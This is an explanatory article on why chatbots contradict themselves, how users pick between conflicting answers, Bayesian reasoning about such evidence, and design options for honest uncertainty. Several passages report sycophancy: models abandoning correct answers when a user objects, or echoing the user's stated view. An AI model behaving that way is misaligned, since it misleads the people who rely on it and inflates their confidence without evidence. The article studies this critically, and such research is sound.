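# How users resolve contradictory AI answers and what that implies for honesty design

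## How do AI systems come to give contradictory answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate answers a word at a time. The same chatbot can answer a factual question one way and contradict itself a few minutes later. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a volunteer who used ChatGPT to find out whether Tesla released its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Because Dropbox was founded in 2007, this changed the answer from no to yes. The volunteer noticed, checked the separate facts in three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

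Answers to the same question are contradictory when they cannot all be true. A user who gets two such answers has to pick one, look elsewhere or give up, and may settle on whichever seemed likely beforehand. How much the contradiction should worry the user depends partly on its cause.

### Where the contradictions come from

The most common cause is chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the software picks one at random, with likelier words picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. At zero, the software always picks the likeliest word. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) gives the default temperature for OpenAI's and Google's models as 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 2, and most public chat interfaces use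 the same value.

Suppose an answer depends on one word, and the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$ and "no" a probability of $1-p$. If the question is asked twice separately, the answers contradict each other with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.6$ that is 48%. At $p = 0.97$ it is about 6%, but a user who asks ten times still has a 26% chance of seeing at least one "no". Real answers are more complicated, because a model usually writes many words before it reaches a conclusion, and an unlikely word sampled early can change the rest of the answer.

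According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), random draws explain most of the variation, and low consistency is mostly a problem of small models. Ten repetitions of the same test gave nearly the same total score. But models with almost equal scores differed a lot in how consistently they answered individual questions, so a model's accuracy score gives little indication of whether a user who asks the same question twice will get the same answer.

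Setting the temperature to zero does not completely remove the problem. Epstein (2026) ran one model twice at temperature zero on *AusClinBench*, a test of whether models know current Australian medical rules, and got matching results on 276 of 284 answers. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Rewording the question adds to the variation, though perhaps less than one would expect. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in opposite ways, for instance "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Because a "yes" to one wording can mean the same as a "no" to its opposite, they had another model judge whether each answer put the medical outcome higher, lower or the same under the treatment,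 or left it uncertain. Two answers to the same positive wording agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time. Changing the wording therefore lowered agreement by about four points, while answers to the same wording already disagreed 24% of the time. Some of that 24% is mild disagreement, such as "higher" against "uncertain", which is not a flat contradiction.

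A model can also change its answer when a user objects, because models have some tendency to agree with the user even when this makes their answers less accurate. Researchers call this sycophancy. When Epstein challenged correct answers with a one-line objection, most of ten models kept their answers, but one changed its answer 20% of the time.

Models also contradict each other because they learn from different text, up to different dates. These contradictions often come from conflicts between sources. Epstein asked 28 models for the minimum length of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager after one attack of acute rheumatic fever. Nineteen gave five years, the figure in the Australian guideline since 2020. Eight gave ten years, the older figure, which appears in a 2017 review. Epstein had taken the answer key from that review, and so at first marked the five-year answers wrong.

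Of the 153 wrong answers that Epstein could trace, 66% repeated a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave a rule from another country, and 12% gave a value that matched no rule anywhere. Epstein could not classify another 418 wrong answers, so the true mix may differ. When Epstein let ten models search the web, all of them improved, to between 84% and 95% correct, even on questions where the easiest page to find was out of date or foreign. This matters for design because a system could explain to the user that two answers conflict because one uses an old rule and the other a new one, but it would have no such explanation for a conflict caused by randomness in how the model picks words.

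### Kinds of inconsistency

Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, sorted the differences before going on to test how readers respond to them. They took 20 questions from a collection built around popular misconceptions and put them to the version of ChatGPT that was current in September 2023. For each question they made three pairs of answers: one from asking the same thing twice, one from asking and then rephrasing, and one from asking and then adding "Is it a correct answer?" That gave 60 pairs, in which they found five types of inconsistency. Take the question of which country has the highest life expectancy:

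- **Main answer:** one answer names Japan and the other Hong Kong, and the supporting details differ as well.
- **Detail volume:** both name Hong Kong, but one gives more supporting details.
- **Detail content:** both name Hong Kong and give equally many details, but different ones.
- **Detail expansion:** both give the same details, and one develops some of them further.
- **Paraphrasing:** both give the same answer and the same details in different words.

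Paraphrasing was the most common type. It is usually harmless, as are the three types that concern details. From here on, the discussion covers conflicts in the main answer, because the reader has to choose between answers.

### How often models contradict themselves

How consistently a model answers a repeated question depends heavily on the question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy that real users had typed into a chatbot, and put each one to five models, ten times each, at default settings. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The researchers used a program that judges whether one text follows from another to score all 45 pairs among a model's ten answers, and counted the model as consistent on a question if the average score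 met a set threshold.

An average consistency score can hide an occasional flat contradiction. It can also be lower merely because some answers were more specific than others. Two of Claude's answers on whether HTTPS, shown by the padlock in the browser, makes a site safe show how small the conflict can be. Claude said in one that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check on the domain name, and in the other that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers correctly warned the user that a padlock does not make a site safe.

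AI systems give less consistent answers about claims that are harder to settle. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. In 2025, GPT-5 mini, a small free model, was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%. For the remaining 13.2%, it answered "true" at least once and "false" at least once. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 gave mixed answers for 19.8%. Cicek said in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, "There were several cases where there were five true, five false."

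The 13.9% are arguably more troubling, because a user who re-asks one of those questions gets the same answer each time and so has no warning. Kim, Wu and colleagues found something similar across models. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models they tested, at 97.4%, but it gave the worst advice. It answered only 47% of the questions well, compared with 98% for GPT 5.5.

Some published scores overstate how consistent AI answers are. Dalla Pria and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each and then in five reworded forms, and reported average similarity between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1. Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then compares the lists. Two paragraphs on whether bird flu passes through breast milk could differ only by a "not" and still score high. Yun and colleagues used a similar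 measure and also compared the answers' conclusions. Opposite wordings lowered average similarity by no more than 0.03 in any model, but the conclusions disagreed noticeably more often. Kim, Wu and colleagues tried similarity scores on 50 pairs of answers but chose to compare conclusions instead, because the results better matched their own reading.

Epstein reports that ten models kept the same answer between 67% and 93% of the time when questions were reworded, but the test covered only 15 questions and used scripts outside the benchmark's own software. The figures for repeating the same question are firmer. They suggest that a leading model of early 2026 gives inconsistent answers to somewhere between 3% and 8% of everyday advice questions when asked each one ten times, and that some of these inconsistencies are differences in detail. The rate can be higher when a smaller model is tested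 on contested claims, as with GPT-5 mini's 13%.

### How experiments measure what users do

Much of the research on AI advice uses a design from older studies of advice between people. In this judge-advisor design, a participant answers a question, receives advice, and then answers again. For example, someone guesses that Dropbox came first, reads an AI answer naming Tesla, and gives a final answer. The first answer records the participant's prior belief, or what they thought likely before seeing the advice. Without it, researchers can't easily tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI was persuaded or already held that view.

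The simplest measure from this design is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person adopts its answer. If 50 participants first disagree with the AI and 20 of them switch to its answer, the switch fraction is 0.4. This measures only the AI's influence, not accuracy, so the 20 who switched may have corrected a mistake or adopted one.

Researchers therefore also look at whether the AI was right. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as when a user accepts an outdated vaccine rule. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, as when a user keeps to an old rule after the AI gives the new one. A user who accepts the correct vaccine rule and rejects the outdated one shows appropriate reliance.

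The study with the Tesla question shows why the distinction matters. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 participants each answer three questions with ChatGPT's help, for a total of 48 cases. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them, leaving one case of underreliance. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in 9. In the remaining case, ChatGPT gave no answer at first. The high overall rate of agreement, 42 out of 47, obscures how often participants agreed with wrong answers. The sample is tiny, and the researchers offer the counts only as context. Participants also didn't commit to an answer before consulting ChatGPT, so the counts can't show how many of them it persuaded.

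All of these measures depend on the AI giving one answer, which the user follows or rejects. When it gives two contradictory answers, a user can follow the AI and still keep a prior belief by choosing the answer that fits it. An experiment on contradictory answers therefore has to record what the person believed at the start, which answer they chose, and which one was correct.

### What honesty asks of the system

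An AI can be wrong without being dishonest, so contradictory answers do not prove that it lied. The honesty rules in the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 cover sincere assertions, which are claims Claude makes in its own voice as true. A user who asks for one essay in favour of a policy and another against it gets contradictory texts without being deceived. For sincere assertions, Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and never to create a false impression, whether through a false statement or a technically true but misleading one.

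OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of August 18, 2026, that added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version, including "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". OpenAI ranked "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a level below the other two, and its *Model Spec* (2025) does not let customization override anything above a guideline. At least at that time, OpenAI seems to have treated failing to express uncertainty as a lesser fault than lying.

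Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. If a model labels a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty should be right. Models have trouble with this when they use words instead of numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and had them choose a phrase for each on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly repeated the same phrase for the same forecast, but they did not reliably move up the scale as the probability rose, so consistent wording can still mislead. They did even worse when they had to describe how uncertain a forecast was.

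A model might answer the same question "yes" six times out of ten and "no" the other four, each time as a plain statement of fact. Neither answer is necessarily a lie, but most users will see only one of them, and it will look far more settled than it is.

Developers have three main options, which the Tesla question illustrates. The system can show its uncertainty or the disagreement, for instance by giving both dates and saying the matter is unsettled. It can abstain, or decline to answer, because its confidence is too low. Or it can reconcile the answers by explaining that Tesla unveiled its first car in 2006 and began deliveries in 2008, and that 2006 better answers a question about a debut.

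## What would an unbiased user conclude from contradictory answers?

To judge how people handle contradictory answers, we need to know how they ought to handle them. Suppose a man thinks it is probably safe to drink wine with a medicine he takes. He asks a chatbot twice, and it answers first that the combination is safe and then that it is not. He still believes it is safe. He could have any of three reasons for keeping his belief, although doing so looks like confirmation bias, which means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes.

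A user who gets contradictory answers about whether he can drink wine with his medicine might believe the one that says he can for any of three reasons. That answer may have been more probable from the start, for instance because he has read the leaflet in the packet. He may believe it because he wants the wine, which would be motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Or he may believe it because that takes the least effort, since doubting it would mean phoning a pharmacist.

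An unbiased user may stop checking contradictory answers because more checking takes effort, but that doesn't justify more confidence in either answer. As the philosopher Kelly points out in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, how long to think about a question is a practical matter, and someone with a flight to catch may reasonably stop early. How confident they should be still depends only on the evidence.

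Belief and wish are harder to tell apart, because people often hope for what they expect. A clean test would compare two people who both think an answer is 70% likely, one hoping it is true and the other dreading it. After seeing the same evidence, they should be equally confident. *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies with 4,010 participants, comes close to this test. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before learning whether its results suited their side, while others rated it after. In the second group, wishes and prior beliefs each shifted the ratings. The shift from wishes is an error, but the shift from prior beliefs may be partly reasonable.

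### How far belief should move

An unbiased user would follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, which is easiest to use with odds. Let A be "safe" and B be "not safe", and suppose the man gives A a 70% probability, or odds of 7 to 3. After each answer, he multiplies his odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that answer if A is true divided by the chance of getting it if B is true.

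Suppose he consults two independent sources, each right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. An answer of A has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and an answer of B has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. If one source answers A and the other B, his new odds are $\frac{7}{3} \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{7}{3}$. The two answers cancel, so he should remain 70% confident in A.

Siding with a prior belief is therefore not in itself a bias. Unbiased participants who saw one A and one B would all pick the answer they started with. Participants would show bias if their confidence rose, or if they kept their answer when the evidence favored the other one. If a third independent source gives B, the odds on A become $\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{7}{12}$, and belief in A should fall to about 37%. With only two answers, belief in A should fall to 28% if the A comes from a source that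 is right 60% of the time and the B from one that is right 90% of the time.

Whether the man should drink the wine also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) calculates how probable a claim must be before one acts on it by dividing the harm of wrongly accepting it by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If a bad reaction would be nine times worse than skipping the wine needlessly, the threshold is 9/10, so the man should skip it even though he is 70% sure that it is safe. High stakes can thus justify requiring more confidence in one answer than in the other before acting on it, but MacCoun notes that they can't justify reading the same evidence differently.

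### When the answers share their errors

Asking a chatbot the same question three times provides less evidence than asking three independent sources. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time on average may be nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. Its second answer to a question will then probably repeat its first whether or not the first was correct, so the repetition is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

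Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how little information a model's repeated answers add. They had seven models judge, ten times each, whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched the correct ones. They then calculated the correlation $\rho$ between a model's repeated judgements, which is 0 if the judgements are independent and 1 if they are always identical. On a test with about as many right answers as wrong ones, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93. $N$ answers with correlation $\rho$ are worth $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.8$, three answers are worth 1.15 independent ones, ten are worth 1.22, and no number is worth more than 1.25.

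We can also rework the wine example with their statistical model, which gives each question its own tendency toward one answer. The table shows how strongly the man should believe A if he starts out 70% confident in it and the answers are right 80% of the time on average.

| Answers received | Independent sources | One model, $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 70% | 70% |
| One B | 37% | 37% |
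| Two Bs | 13% | 34% |
| Two Bs, one A | 37% | 67% |
| Ten Bs | under 0.001% | 28% |

A user who still favours answer A after getting B twice and A once is making a mistake if the answers came from three independent sources, but not if they came from one chatbot. Getting both answers from the same chatbot shows that its answers to this question are inconsistent, so one extra B is weak evidence.

The exact figures depend on the model and the task. Zhang and Martinez tested models that are small by current standards, and had them grade answers instead of giving advice. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the same problem in competition mathematics, where a model repeats its systematic mistakes across attempts. Prompting it to use a different strategy each time did not solve the problem. Larger models may not solve it either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues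 (2025) tested nine models of different sizes and sampled 15 more responses for each wrong answer. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but errors that stayed the same were not.

Asking a different company's model helps less than users might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and found that their votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human readers as right, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. That is less likely for questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that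 missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Of the questions that one model consistently got wrong, only 9.6% led a larger model from another company to make the same error consistently. This is compatible with the 87% figure, which covers only models that had already failed and were choosing from a short list of options, which makes the same mistake more likely. The 9.6% also reflects questions that the larger model got right, and wrong answers in free text can differ in many more ways. A second model is therefore most useful when it is better than the first and the question is open-ended. This advantage may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models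 agree more often when both are wrong.

Agreement is even weaker evidence if the man has told the chatbot what he thinks. If a sycophantic chatbot would answer A because he believes it, whether or not A is true, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that if he doesn't realise this, he treats each repetition of his own view as new evidence and grows more confident without getting closer to the truth, even though he applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step.

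### Asking until the favoured answer appears

Suppose a model answers a question with B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time. A user who hopes for A asks up to five times and stops at the first A. The chance of five Bs in a row is $0.8^5$, about 33%, so this user has about a 67% chance of getting an A, compared with 20% from asking once. A user who hopes for B and follows the same plan would nearly always get it, so about two times in three the two users would get opposite answers from the same model.

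Neither user has to misread an answer. The user who hopes for A may read every B correctly, but he asks again after a B and stops after an A, so his last answer is far more likely to be A than a typical answer is. Counting all his answers honestly doesn't fully correct for this. If he uses the share of As he saw to estimate how often the model gives A, his estimate will average 36% when the true rate is 20%, because he never collects the Bs that would have followed an early A.

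Suppose again that a user gives A 70%, and that he asks up to five times, stopping if he gets an A. Each answer comes from a new independent source that is right 80% of the time. If A is true, he will almost certainly get an A within five tries, but if B is true, he will still get one 67% of the time. Finding an A therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, which should take him from 70% to 78%. If he treats that A as the only answer he asked for, he uses a ratio of 4 and ends up at 90%. He can avoid this error by counting every answer. After B, B, A, Bayes' rule puts him at 37%, regardless of why he stopped.

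His mistake is recognizable because he could have predicted its effect on his confidence. By Bayes' rule, the confidence he expects to have afterwards, averaged over everything that might happen, must equal his current confidence. If he counts only his last answer, he starts at 70% but can expect to average about 85%. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* argues that political beliefs often drift predictably, which standard Bayesian accounts of polarization can't explain. Dorst also thinks such drift can be rational, but *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this.

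Whoever is right, the case of a user who re-asks selectively is easier to judge, because he knows what filtered his evidence. Kelly imagines a friend who passes on only unflattering news about a man named Leopold. People who hear this news can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn what the friend is doing, at which point they should adjust their opinion. The selective re-asker does the filtering himself, and this is common, since people re-test unwelcome results more readily than welcome ones.

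### When it is reasonable to doubt a surprising answer

All these calculations assume that the user knows how reliable each source is. Usually the user doesn't, so a surprising answer is also evidence about the reliability of its source. If a chatbot dates the first moon landing to 1996, for example, an unbiased user would mainly conclude that the chatbot is unreliable.

Koehler tested this kind of judgement in two 1993 studies that MacCoun summarises. In one, Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research of low or high quality. They rated research more favourably when it agreed with their beliefs, especially if the beliefs were strong. In the other, expert sceptics and parapsychologists did the same with research on extrasensory perception, the sceptics more so.

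By Bayes' rule, even an unbiased user should trust a source less when it contradicts him, and the surer he was of his own answer, the more his trust should fall. Suppose he thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time. He asks it a question with two possible answers, A and B, and thinks A is 70% likely to be correct. If the chatbot answers A, he should raise the chance that it is good from 50% to 58%. If it answers B, he should lower that chance to 39%, or to 16% if he had been 95% sure of A.

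But he must not then use the lower rating to defend the belief that led him to lower it. This chatbot's answer of B should reduce his confidence in A from 70% to 47%. Suppose he instead first lowers the chance that the chatbot is good to 39%, and then uses that figure to decide how much weight its answer deserves. He ends at 53% because he has counted his original 70% twice, so he still favors A when he should lean slightly toward B.

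Lord, Ross and Lepper made the same distinction in 1979. They gave 48 supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with opposite results, and each group rated the study that agreed with its view more highly. The researchers did not object to that, but they did object to participants then using the studies to strengthen the belief that had influenced their ratings. MacCoun finds strong evidence in later work that people rate studies they agree with more highly, but only weak evidence that mixed results push the two sides further apart.

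Users can make the same mistake with vague answers. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call it double updating. People interpret an unclear piece of evidence to fit their belief, remember only that interpretation, and count it as if the evidence had been clear. In their example, one person starts out 75% confident in A and another 25%, and both see the same evidence. Three pieces favour A, one favours B, and three could be read either way. If each clear piece doubles or halves the odds of A, and both people ignore the unclear ones, they should end at 92% and 57%. If they instead count each unclear piece as support for the side they already favour, they end at 99% and 14%.

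Fryer and colleagues showed more than 600 people research summaries on climate change and the death penalty, and over half moved further from the average view on at least one topic. The researchers concede that no such experiment can rule out Bayesian updating, because participants might hold background beliefs that make the shift reasonable. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton found a similar error in a different task. People had to decide which of two causes had produced an effect, then revise their estimates of how often each cause produces it.

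Kelly proposes checking whether the order of the evidence affects the conclusion, which it should not. Suppose two people with no opinion receive the same two contradictory answers in opposite orders. If each adopts the first answer and discounts the second for disagreeing with it, they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so at least one of them has made a mistake.

Kelly defends looking harder at surprising answers. A user who checks an unexpected answer and finds that it rests on a superseded rule has a good reason to reject it, even if he would never have checked the answer he expected. But once he knows that he checks only surprising answers, he should be a little less sure of the ones he hasn't checked.

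## Which answer do users choose when one AI contradicts itself?

A user who gets two opposite answers from the same chatbot should, by Bayes' rule, end up about as confident as before. Few experiments have tested what people do. The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used passages from a long-outdated version of ChatGPT. They asked people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, showed them passages that named either the United Kingdom or Germany, and asked again.

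### Two passages against one

The correct answer was the United Kingdom. Lee and colleagues sent the question to ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage for each country. They edited the two passages to make the same supporting points, one about British universities and research institutions and the other about German ones. They then paraphrased these to get three passages for each country.

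The 252 participants, from the United States and Britain, first named a country and rated their confidence. They then read one, two or three passages and answered three questions, the first of which asked about the country again. They could not search the web or question the chatbot. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of their passages.

| Passages read | People who first disagreed | People who switched |
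|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 42 | 40 (95%) |
| Two for the UK, one for Germany | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| Two for Germany, one for the UK | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| One for each country | not calculated | not calculated |

Altogether, 54 of 57 people switched answers when nothing they read disagreed, compared with 38 of 54 when three passages split two to one. The dissenting passage reduced the AI's influence by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so there is no sign in these counts that it helped people tell which answer was correct.

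Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and then read two passages supporting Germany, 11 gave it up even though the third passage supported it. Few participants had much of a prior belief to cling to, since only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or could guess the answer. Someone who is guessing can reasonably switch on weak evidence, such as a two-to-one split from a single chatbot.

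Thirty-six participants read one passage for each country, which is like a user asking twice and getting two different answers. Their switch fraction would be the most relevant figure here, but Lee and colleagues did not calculate it because they measured switching toward the majority answer, and a tie has no majority.

### How participants chose between passages

Participants explained their answers in writing afterwards, and some of those who read three passages had chosen the answer that appeared most often. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues concluded that most people who read three passages went with the majority and ignored the correct passage when the other two disagreed with it.

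Choosing the most common answer fails when a model is wrong more often than it is right. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, sets of ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. One question was a puzzle that asked which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but in one set, eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira. A participant who worked on this puzzle said they would have been inclined to trust a single answer, but that seeing a bunch of different ones suggested the model "has no idea what it's talking about". That reaction is sensible, but it still leaves the user without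 an answer.

The order of the passages mattered too. Lee and colleagues showed participants the passages side by side and assumed that they read from left to right. Participants did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse on the question about the country when the first passage was wrong, after adjusting for how many passages were right. An unbiased reader would reach the same conclusion in either order, so this is better evidence of a real error than the switching figures.

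Other participants said they chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent", even though the researchers had edited the passages to make the same points. These participants may have reacted to small differences in wording, or chosen for some other reason and justified the choice afterwards. Their written explanations aren't enough to tell which.

A few people did mention what they already believed. One chose the passage that fitted their prior knowledge. Another, who had read two passages, noted that one matched their first answer, "so that may suggest it could be correct". The match is evidence for that answer, but the other passage is equally strong evidence against it. If this participant became more confident as a result, they counted only the evidence for their answer.

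Reading contradictory passages also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's capacity by about 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. Most of those who commented doubted that the AI understood the information, but some still found its reasoning sound. One who had read two passages asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?"

Lee and colleagues also report that contradictions improved comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The two groups had similar average scores, and the benefit appeared only after adjusting for other factors, such as the share of correct passages. It came from the question about the country and one about a detail that the passages worded differently, but not from a third about a detail that was the same in every passage. Some participants said the differences made them stop and read more carefully, which fits this pattern. With three passages the overall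 benefit disappeared, perhaps because people skimmed the extra text.

"Comprehension" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because the score partly measures whether people ended up with the right answer. The first question seems to have counted only the UK as correct, so someone who read only passages about Germany and answered "Germany" would have been marked wrong despite understanding them.

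### Contradictions inside a single answer

Later experiments examined contradictions within a single response, where a chatbot gives an answer and then undermines it in the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues followed their small study of ChatGPT users with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions and saw one response to each from a fictitious AI system named Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to sources.

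Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Without sources, agreement with correct answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta explained itself, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. When Theta gave no explanation, agreement with its wrong answers averaged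 about 73%. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of adding an explanation, but did little more.

These figures are based on only three contradictory explanations, out of 12 explanations for wrong answers. The researchers had not planned the contradictions and noticed them only after ChatGPT had written the text. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in ways that made people doubt Theta anyway. The contradictions also gave readers useful information. Another response said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A reader may have rejected that answer because of the numbers rather than a general distrust of inconsistent answers.

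None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also put people off correct answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested this in a larger experiment in August 2025. They gave 604 people questions from the same set and put contradictions into half of Theta's correct answers and half of its wrong ones. In one response, for example, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that diving in the area is completely banned.

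People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it was inconsistent. Whether Theta was right made no clear difference, though people agreed with it more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have started out with mistaken beliefs about these questions, but could not check this because they did not ask participants for their answers in advance.

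Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected Theta's stated answer had to choose the one its contradictory sentence supported. The 62% is therefore the closest thing to a result for a one-against-one tie, and it favours the answer Theta stated outright at the start. It is only a rough guide, because some people probably didn't notice the contradiction, and 15% rejected Theta's answer even when there was none.

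Before the questions, Chen and colleagues showed most participants a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. None of the videos changed how often people agreed with Theta overall, but those who watched the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of inconsistent ones, a gap of 30 points compared with 23 for all participants. Perhaps people who think of a chatbot as a machine that produces text are more likely to treat a contradiction as a fault.

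Being more suspicious of contradictions does not necessarily lead users to better answers. Half of the contradictory responses in this experiment were right, so someone who rejected them all would have done no better on them than by guessing. Real contradictions may be a more useful warning. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' material, they appeared in three of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the 12 correct ones, although asking ChatGPT to defend a false answer may have made them unusually likely.

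### When users can ask again

Participants in these experiments could not ask questions about the text they read, but chatbot users can. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 volunteers use ChatGPT. When the volunteers noticed a contradiction, they took it as a sign of unreliability and often asked more questions to try to resolve it. In one case, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice.

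In the second half of each session, the volunteers repeated the same three tasks using follow-up prompts. The researchers offered examples such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". The volunteers' final answers changed in only 3 of 47 repeated tasks, each time from wrong to right. In two of the three, ChatGPT also switched to the right answer. In the third, ChatGPT was wrong both times, and the volunteer found the right answer over several rounds of questions.

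Follow-up questions led to only three changed answers in 47 tasks, but most of the first answers were already right. At least 11 of the 48 answers in the first half were wrong, so the volunteers corrected roughly a quarter of the wrong answers, and they made no right answers wrong. Some of the 47 tasks involved no contradiction, so the figure can't show how often noticing one changes someone's mind.

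Volunteers' confidence changed more than their answers did, rising in 19 of the repeated tasks and falling in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and one reason for feeling less confident was that it had changed its answer.

Checking sources seems to have helped volunteers more than just asking further questions. Across both halves, volunteers gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a volunteer who had first accepted its answer found the mistake by checking sources.

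Users can also draw out contradictions on purpose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an old OpenAI model. The model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

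These were the successes, but participants overall did slightly worse than the model alone, at 71% correct against 75%. Questioning a chatbot can expose its mistakes, but it can also lead a user to abandon a correct answer or fail to correct a wrong one.

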